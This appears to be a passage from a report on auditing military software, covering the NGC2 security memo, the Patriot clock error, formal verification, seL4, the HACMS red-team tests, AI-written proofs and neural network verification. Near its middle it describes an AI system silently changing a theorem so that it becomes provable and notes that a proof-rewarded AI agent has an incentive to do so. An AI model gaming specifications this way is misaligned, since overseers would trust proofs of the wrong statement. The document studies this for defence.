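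In a memo signed on September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, told the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". The memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. Chiulli wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure."

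BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, a Reuters story, gives the memo's figures. The platform, NGC2, hosted outside companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others had more than 200 vulnerabilities each that still needed to be assessed, so adding up the counts would not give the number of exploitable vulnerabilities in NGC2. Some of the unassessed findings may have been false alarms or duplicates, and others may have been worse than the 25.

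Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That could be true, since the published counts concern other companies' applications, but the platform could still have vulnerabilities that reviewers did not find. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks in that early version.

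The Army has since expanded the system. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners. In *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), it said that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery. By the time of a later exercise in California, described in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command and control, said that each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Scanning continues afterwards. During recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

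These changes address the memo's complaint about unassessed applications, but they are weaker evidence that the software is secure, because none of these accounts gives a new count of vulnerabilities or mentions anyone rebuilding an application from its source. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the system, called it "ready but not done". The Army has asked for $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2027.

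### The Patriot clock error

HCSEC and the Army looked mostly for faults that an attacker could exploit. Reading the code can also find errors that make a weapon fail without an attack. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the system calculated time.

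The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the program had to convert that count into seconds, and its computer could store only 24 bits for each number. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. GAO did not publish the line of code, but its figures match a program that multiplied the count by one tenth and cut the binary number off after 23 places:

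- The stored value is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.00000009537.
- In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
- The calculated time is therefore short by 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.

The radar looked for the missile only inside a predicted area of sky called the range gate. GAO calculated how far the error moved it:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
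|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The battery would have lost the missile at either speed. In Israeli data, the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the error grows steadily, the shift would reach 50 percent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

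A consistent error would have done less harm, because the program used the difference between two times, so most of the error would have cancelled out. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the code but not in others. A reviewer who read only one of the improved parts would have thought the problem was solved.

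The fault was visible in the code, and GAO's staff confirmed it by examining the tracking programs and the machine instructions that caused it. But a reviewer who found it before the war might reasonably have given it low priority, because the Army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After eight hours, the error for an aircraft at that speed would be roughly 18 metres. The fault became deadly when the Army began using the system for days at a time against much faster missiles.

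The Army released corrected software on February 16, nine days before the attack, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after. An auditor who read the newest source code on the day of the attack would have found the clock error fixed, even though the battery was still running the old program. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about a minute and a half. A February 21 message to users included a warning about "very long run times" but no definition of "very long."

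### Whether auditors need the source code

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system accountable. They write mainly about civilian decisions, such as which taxpayers to audit or who wins a visa lottery.

They argue that seeing the source code isn't enough, first because code is hard to read, and they give Heartbleed as an example. A program's behaviour also depends on its inputs, on other software and on the machine it runs on. In machine learning, the code may show how the system learned but not the rule it learned. And people who see the published code can't tell whether that code made the decision about them.

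The cases above support all of this except the point about machine learning, which they don't test. HCSEC's staff read Huawei's code for years without being able to connect it to the equipment in use. A reviewer could not have learned from the Patriot's source code how long a battery in Saudi Arabia had been running, or which version it had. Even with all of NGC2's code, Chiulli could not have known what its users were doing, because the system kept no logs.

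The claim that source code isn't necessary rests on methods that designers can build in from the start, such as formal proof that a program follows a rule, and cryptographic commitments. To make a commitment, an agency publishes a value computed from its secret rule before it makes any decisions, so it can't later switch rules undetected. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince an outsider that a decision followed the committed rule without revealing the rule or the data. After a strike, the drone's owner could prove that the recorded authorisation and position satisfied the release logic without revealing the position. The proof would still be valid if a false satellite signal had corrupted the recorded position.

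Here the cases give less support to Kroll and colleagues. The Patriot case comes closest. Army officials had data from Israeli recordings that showed the drift, and they could have worked out the 20-hour limit by extending the trend, without seeing any code, but they did not do the calculation. Engineers still needed the code to find the cause and correct it. At HCSEC, the binary was enough to count unsafe calls, but the source showed that developers had disguised some of them. The Chinook Mk3's buyers lacked the code and found no substitute for it.

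Kroll and colleagues stress that the alternatives also have to be part of the design, so they can do little for weapons already in service. Even for a new weapon, somebody has to check that the designers proved that the software follows the right rule. Pauline Kim, a law professor, makes a related objection to relying on technical tools. She points out in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in wider social processes. A military equivalent would be a drone crew that trusts the classifier too much.

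A supplier would misuse the argument by citing it as a reason to keep its code from a defence ministry. Kroll and colleagues worry that publishing a rule will help people evade it, but that risk is much smaller when cleared auditors read the code in confidence. They also rate tests by people who can see the code as more powerful than tests from the outside. A later paper, *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), rejects the idea that software is too mysterious to understand. A company that wants to withhold the drone's release logic should have to offer a proof in its place, which it is unlikely to have unless the drone was designed with a proof in mind.

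## Proving properties of conventional software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Unlike a test, which shows what happened in one run, a proof covers every possible run of the program. An engineer first writes the specification, then models the program as a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. The next step is to prove that every possible run of the model satisfies the specification. A computer then checks the proof.

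The checking program is called a proof assistant. The best known are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A proof assistant accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof. The hypothetical drone's release logic is small enough to show how this works.

### A proof for the release logic

The one-line rule `release = authorised AND inside_area` leaves out time. An authorisation may arrive several minutes before the release, and the operator may cancel it in between. Suppose the program therefore stores three values:

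- `mode` is safe, armed or released.
- `auth` is true while the drone holds a valid authorisation.
- `inside` is true if the latest position is in the permitted area.

The drone starts in safe mode with `auth` false. Four events can change the values, and an event has no effect unless its condition is met.

| Event | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A valid authorisation arrives | `mode` is safe | `mode` becomes armed and `auth` becomes true |
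| The operator cancels | `mode` is armed | `mode` becomes safe and `auth` becomes false |
| The position updates | None | `inside` becomes true or false |
| The flight program requests release | `mode` is armed and `inside` is true | `mode` becomes released |

The specification requires `auth` to be true in every reachable state of the drone in which `mode` is released. A reviewer might worry that the release request checks `mode` but not `auth`.

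Engineers can use mathematical induction to prove that a statement about a program holds for runs of any length. They show that the statement is true at the start and that no event can change it from true to false, so it must be true after any number of events.

A direct attempt at the proof fails because the specification restricts only released mode, so it allows the drone to be armed while `auth` is false. From that state, a release request inside the area would break the rule. The drone can never reach that state, but the proof has to show this. The engineer therefore proves a stronger statement, called an invariant: if `mode` is armed or released, then `auth` is true.

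At the start `mode` is safe, so the invariant is true. Now assume it is true before an event:

- An authorisation that takes effect makes `auth` true, as the invariant requires.
- A cancellation that takes effect puts the drone in safe mode, where the invariant requires nothing.
- A position update changes neither `mode` nor `auth`.
- A release request takes effect only in armed mode. By assumption `auth` is already true there, and the request doesn't change it.

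No event can break the invariant, so it is true in every reachable state, and the specification follows from it.

The rule about the permitted area should say that `inside` is true at the moment `mode` changes to released, which follows directly from the condition on the release request. The simpler rule "If `mode` is released, then `inside` is true" would be false as soon as the drone flew home.

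A failed proof can also be useful. Suppose a programmer wrote the cancellation code to set `auth` to false but forgot to make it change the mode. The proof would fail at the cancellation step, which would point to the dangerous sequence of authorising, cancelling and then requesting release. Testers who tried each event separately would have missed it.

This model has only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, so a computer could also check it by visiting every state, a method called model checking. If the program stored an expiry time as a 64-bit number, there would be about 18 billion billion times as many combinations, but the proof by induction would need only a few more lines.

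### What the proof takes for granted

The result is about the model, and it applies to the aircraft only under several assumptions. One is that the hardware works. If a fault in a memory chip flips the bit that stores `auth`, the drone could release its weapon without authorisation even though the proof is correct.

A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards recount in *The HACMS program* (2017). Some were in CompCert, a compiler whose developer had proved it correct, but they were in a part the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six years of computer time testing the part the proof did cover and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

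The proof also takes the position reading as given. The navigation code supplies the value of `inside`, so a false satellite signal could lead to a release in the wrong place without breaking any rule in the model.

The proof also cannot show that the specification matches what its author meant. The specification above has a serious gap because it does not require the authorisation to be recent. If an operator authorises an attack on Monday and nobody cancels it, the specification allows the drone to release its weapon on Thursday. "Valid" also means only that the message passed a cryptographic check, so an authorisation can be valid even if the operator was looking at the wrong target.

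Finally, the model assumes that only the four listed events can change `auth`. In a real drone, a radio message longer than the memory set aside for it might overwrite the value. To rule that out, an engineer could prove that every other program on the computer is free of such flaws, or prove that the operating system stops programs from overwriting each other's memory. The second option is usually much less work.

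### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of the system that has full control of the hardware and decides what every other program may do. It is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept it as small as possible. At the time of the first complete proof in 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed it. The researchers verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 for every line of code.

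The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one states what each operation should do, a more detailed one states how, and below that is the C code. The researchers proved that each lower description allows only behavior that the one above it permits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) describes a later proof that links the C code to the binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

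Klein and colleagues also proved that a program cannot alter data without permission or gain more authority than the system's configuration allows. They also proved that engineers can divide the computer into partitions so that information does not leak from one to another. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

Fisher and colleagues estimate that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and developing the necessary tools and methods took nine. The proof therefore took more than five times as much work as the kernel itself, even excluding the tools and methods. The verified kernel is fast enough for practical use. Sending a basic message between two programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on a similar kernel without a proof.

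Klein and colleagues still assume that the handwritten assembly code, the startup code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware are correct. In 2014 the proofs covered versions for certain ARM processors but not the version for the x86 chips common in desktop computers. If a supplier says that a drone "runs seL4", an auditor therefore still needs to know which version it runs, on which processor and in what configuration.

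On the drone, engineers could put the release logic in one partition and the camera software in another. An attacker who took over the camera software would then be unable to overwrite `auth`, but could still use the software to send false labels to the operator, because the drone needs that channel to function.

### The HACMS attack tests

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small open-source quadcopter and then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

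A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each phase, which lasted about 18 months. The team had the source code and all the design documents, so the security of the aircraft could not depend on secrecy. The hackers had to attack remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

In the first test, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

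The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, largely in a new language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually take effect. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It kept most of the original functions, including about 80 percent of satellite-guided route following. After another six weeks, the red team had not found a way in.

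For the harder second phase, the researchers added a computer running seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. They gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux partition, as if an attack had already partly succeeded. In six weeks the team could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one attack while the quadcopter was flying, they destroyed the camera program, but every function needed for flight kept working. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

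In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The geofence resembles the invented drone's position check. In the demonstration, the Little Bird stayed in its zone both when a disloyal technician loaded malicious software and when a camera had malicious software already installed.

The first-phase result is limited evidence for proof. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so ordinary good engineering might also have kept the red team out, and the programme had no comparison aircraft rebuilt by skilled programmers without proofs. The second-phase result is more convincing because the attackers started inside the aircraft and were stopped exactly where the seL4 proof implied they would be. Still, a failed attack shows only that one team did not succeed in six weeks. The guarantees also did not cover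 jamming, which is one of the first things an enemy would try against a military drone.

Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, drew practical lessons from the programme and similar projects. They advise engineers to verify only the code that the rest depends on, and to write the proof along with the program instead of adding it to finished code. The second recommendation is discouraging for auditors, who usually receive a finished product.

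### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem limits static analysis tools, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, like seL4's. Under the theorem, for any nontrivial property of what programs do (one that some programs have and others don't), no single method can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever release a weapon without authorisation. If such a checker existed, someone could take any harmless calculation and add a final line that releases the weapon without authorisation. The new program would break the rule if, and only if, the calculation finished. The checker could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

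The theorem still allows people to prove a property of a particular program. The release logic above and seL4 both have such proofs. Engineers can also avoid difficult cases by keeping programs simple. The HACMS researchers wrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language deliberately designed not to express every possible program, which makes its programs easier to analyse.

The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A drone's computer has a finite number of states, so in principle another computer could check them all. But one megabyte of memory can hold 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ different combinations of bits, far too many for any computer to check.

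Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking a finished one is routine. A ministry can therefore require the supplier to deliver a proof along with the code. If the supplier can't find a proof, it can simplify the program until it finds one.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to find. When the coding agent Claude Code was new, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the software research company Galois, described it as able to complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed a human "project manager". Galois also worked on the HACMS quadcopter.

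Results on seL4 in early 2026 were mixed. In one example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models failed to prove one of the kernel's theorems, even after several attempts to correct their errors. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on explanations of existing seL4 proofs. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, on a different set of 340 theorems. The model is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which would suit a ministry that cannot send weapons code to an outside service.

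Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by the autumn, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

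The guarantee is narrow, covering 239 places where tests feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check if it runs on a modelled processor and operating system. Such a proof for the drone's radio library would rule out the overflow that overwrites `auth`, but the library could still misread a message. Claude had to repair bugs in some programs before it could prove the property, and it could not prove it for others.

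At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is authentication, which also matters for the drone's authorisation messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so they do not depend on a compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on the binary and describes a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish.

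These projects weaken both the advice against verifying finished code and the claim by Kroll and colleagues that designers have to plan for such methods from the start. An auditor with a drone's binary could now reasonably try to prove that no radio message can crash the program, even if the supplier never planned for a proof. Proving that the whole program does what it should is still much harder, because someone has to specify what it should do.

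AI systems can also write the program and the proof together. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly code for six processor families. Each algorithm has a proof in Lean that the code computes the right result and that its running time does not reveal secrets.

The savings are difficult to express as a single figure. seL4's 20 person-years produced a proof of complete correctness and new methods for writing such proofs, while Anthropic's few weeks produced a much weaker guarantee for many more programs. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a closer comparison. In July 2025, a proof about the company's blockchain software took four person-weeks by hand. Its engineers would now expect AI agents to do more than 95 percent of the work, leaving about one day for a person. The engineers know the task well,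 but they did not repeat the proof to check their estimate.

Some auditors already work this way. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits reviewed a system for running blockchain programs. Over six months, AI agents built the analysis tools and a Lean model, which led to 95 machine-checked proofs. The tools also exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. A similar flaw in the drone could let an enemy forge an authorisation.

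### Who decides what to prove

Nobody needs to read most of these proofs. The Signal work produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, mainly the specifications and a description of the processor. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than ten years of full-time work to read the proofs but about 87 hours to read the trusted part. The trusted part would actually take longer because formal specifications are dense, but a small team could manage it.

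Reviewers should also check how the proof assistant accepted the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends extra tests when AI wrote the code. In August 2026, a Lean developer described a bug in Lean's core that could have let it accept a false proof. A second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

A wrong specification is a bigger danger, because every proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a system that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. The system received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It made x a whole number without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the claim became provable.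 An AI agent whose reward depends on finishing a proof has an incentive to change the statement in this way.

The model of the software can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, and it returned essentially the textbook version of the method. The model passed every check but reflected little of etcd's actual code. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading AI systems scored almost 100 percent on the grammar of such models but about 46 percent on whether the models matched the software. They work for a company that sells verification, but the figures come from other researchers' benchmarks.

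People make these mistakes as well. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to examine a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, all of which the people who built the benchmark had accepted. AI is therefore good at critiquing specifications, and a ministry should use it to check its own.

Several checks that take little effort would help with the drone. A controller that never releases a weapon satisfies the rule against unauthorised release, so reviewers should also ask for a proof that a valid authorisation inside the area allows a release. They can put the cancellation bug back into the program and confirm that the proof fails. To test the model, they can run it and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

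These checks can't determine what a ministry's drone ought to do. The people who answer for the weapon should decide how long an authorisation lasts, whether it covers one vehicle or everything in the area, and what `inside` should mean when the position is uncertain by 30 metres, because these are military and legal decisions. An AI system can propose wording and point out gaps, but it can't determine which risks the ministry is willing to accept.

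Once officials have made those decisions, engineers can state the release rule in a few lines. They can't do the same for the drone's classifier, because nobody knows how to define a tank in terms of pixels.

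## Verifying and testing neural networks

Engineers can still prove narrower statements about the invented drone's classifier. These usually have the form "for every input in a stated range, the output stays in a stated range." An example is "if every pixel of this photograph changes by at most 1 percent, the label stays the same." A program called a verifier reads the network's weights and the statement, then proves the statement, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

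### A proof about a two-input network

Suppose a small classifier again measures a vehicle's outline (x₁) and engine heat (x₂). It computes the score

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

and labels the vehicle military if y is above 0. ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. An auditor wants to know whether an enemy could hide a certain armoured vehicle by cooling its engine. The question is whether y is positive whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2.

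The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each step separately:

- x₁ − x₂ is between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is between 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and ReLU leaves it unchanged too.
- y is therefore between 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails, but the auditor has not found a vehicle that the network mislabels. To reach −0.1, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second, but each vehicle has only one value of x₁. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, although they often work well in practice.

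A more careful verifier keeps the formulas instead of replacing them with ranges. Neither ReLU ever receives a negative number here, so

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2x₂

The outline cancels out. Since x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The network labels every such vehicle as military, including those nobody has tested.

A verifier could also have made interval arithmetic work by splitting the range of x₁ into four pieces, each 0.05 wide. The method then gives a score of at least 0.05 in every piece. The best current tools carry formulas through the network as far as they can, and split the problem when the formulas aren't precise enough.

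Splitting can require a lot of computation. If x₁ may fall as low as 0.3, the second ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and the score follows a different formula on each side of zero. When x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, the score is still 0.5 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the second term is 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.1. The property is true, but the proof now has two cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method avoids this growth for every network.

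Developers can make a network easier to verify. The single step ReLU(0.5 − 2x₂) gives exactly the same scores as the network above within the original ranges, and interval arithmetic immediately proves that those scores are positive. A ministry that wants proofs should therefore ask for them before the supplier trains the network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too big for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in about three megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, from no turn to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses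 the one with the lowest score.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wrote down ten properties the networks should have and built a verifier to check them. One property is that "no turn" must not get the best score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this property exactly because the network receives every quantity in it as a number.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The task is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example for users of commercial engineering software.

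The tools proved 139 of the 186 statements and found counterexamples to the other 47. Most of the counterexamples concern a rule that "no turn" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that breaks this rule may advise an unnecessary turn, which is a fault but probably not dangerous. Even a complete set of proofs would not rule out a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond to the advice over the following seconds.

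A ministry could reasonably demand proofs like these if the invented drone used a small network to avoid collisions or control its motors, but they would be harder to produce for the classifier.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 checks on networks that ranged from about 100 parameters, or weights, to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. Its results varied widely with the type of network and property:

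| What the check concerns | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, with slightly altered images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predicted remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
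| Traffic signs, with altered images | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, with a slightly moved camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyday objects, with altered pixels | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every statement about the largest network but left more than a third of those about the vision transformers unsettled, although the transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the test's designers cut the transformers to two or three layers to make them manageable. These networks classify only about 60 percent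 of ordinary test images correctly. No network in the competition comes close to the size of a modern language model.

The ranges in the statements can also be tiny. In the indoor test, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a four-thousandth of a degree. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in half a microsecond. Such a proof rules out some strange failures, but it doesn't show what happens when the drone approaches from the other side of the road, which a commander would want to know.

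Training a network so that proofs can cover wider ranges of input currently makes it less accurate. One set of networks in the 2026 competition was trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small colour pictures, using methods meant to make proofs possible. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 in these values labelled 83.5 percent of normal pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would still label 66 percent correctly after any such change. For a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of these pictures correctly, so a ministry that insisted on proofs for the drone's classifier might get a less accurate one.

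Some of the tools also give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect results or counterexamples that did not work. Wrongly reported proofs are especially hard to catch, because a rival tool can expose them only by finding a counterexample. For instance, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements about the vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The test's designers had also removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that reported "proved" every time would probably have scored just as well.

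The remedy, which already works for conventional software, is to require a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, an auditor should run at least two unrelated verifiers. New verifiers are becoming easier to write. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, and it finished a close second with no recorded errors in the main part of the competition.

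### "Lawful target" has no formula

All of these properties are relations between numbers. A lawyer reviewing the drone asks instead whether the vehicles it labels as military are lawful targets. Under international humanitarian law, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

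Much of that information is not in the image. Suppose two identical lorries drive down the same road, one carrying shells and the other flour. The camera records the same pixels for both, so the classifier must give them the same label, and no training could make it right about both. A tank is easier to recognise, but its crew may have surrendered. Even a lawful target may be too close to a school for an attack to be proportionate.

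Engineers prove a substitute for correctness, usually that small changes to an image do not alter its label. This helps against an enemy who paints odd patterns on a vehicle, but only if the original label is right. If the classifier labels a delivery van as military, a verifier may well prove that it will keep doing so under every small change in lighting.

Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing definition. One set of checks in the competition uses a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier then examines this generator and the network that estimates distance from its pictures as a single system. Engineers can then state a property such as "the estimated distance is close to the true one" without defining a vehicle in pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw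 a vehicle under a camouflage net, the result does not apply to such vehicles, whether the proof succeeds or fails.

Systems that plan attacks have the same problem on a larger scale. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, staff and AI tools planned how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons (Breaking Defense, 2025). The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. Engineers could write a formal check that an aircraft has enough fuel for its route, but not that a plan is sensible. People would have to judge that, and they would soon fall behind tools this fast.

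### Proofs about ideal numbers

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a drone's computer rounds numbers, which can change the small classifier's label. When x₁ is 0.5, the exact score is 0.5 − 2x₂ for every x₂ up to 0.25, and it is positive unless x₂ is 0.25. If x₂ is 0.2499999999, the score is 0.0000000002, and the vehicle counts as military. A computer that uses ordinary single-precision numbers, which hold about seven digits, stores this x₂ as 0.25. The score is then exactly 0, so the drone wrongly labels the vehicle civilian even though the proof is correct.

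In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed pictures that real image networks mislabelled, even though a verifier had proved, assuming exact arithmetic, that no such pictures existed.

Different hardware can also round differently, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in another order. The competition's organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they tightened the rules to require that a counterexample's input be exactly within the stated range. A counterexample still earns full points if its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, but such a near miss does not count as evidence against a rival's proof.

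In one set of 50 checks on an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results for 50 checks, so at least one statement must have been both "proved" and "violated". The organisers penalised nobody, and the disputed statement was presumably a borderline case.

An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by asking for a margin larger than the rounding error. Within the original ranges, the small classifier's score is always at least 0.1, far more than any rounding error in such a short calculation. Some tools also account for rounding in the proof, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

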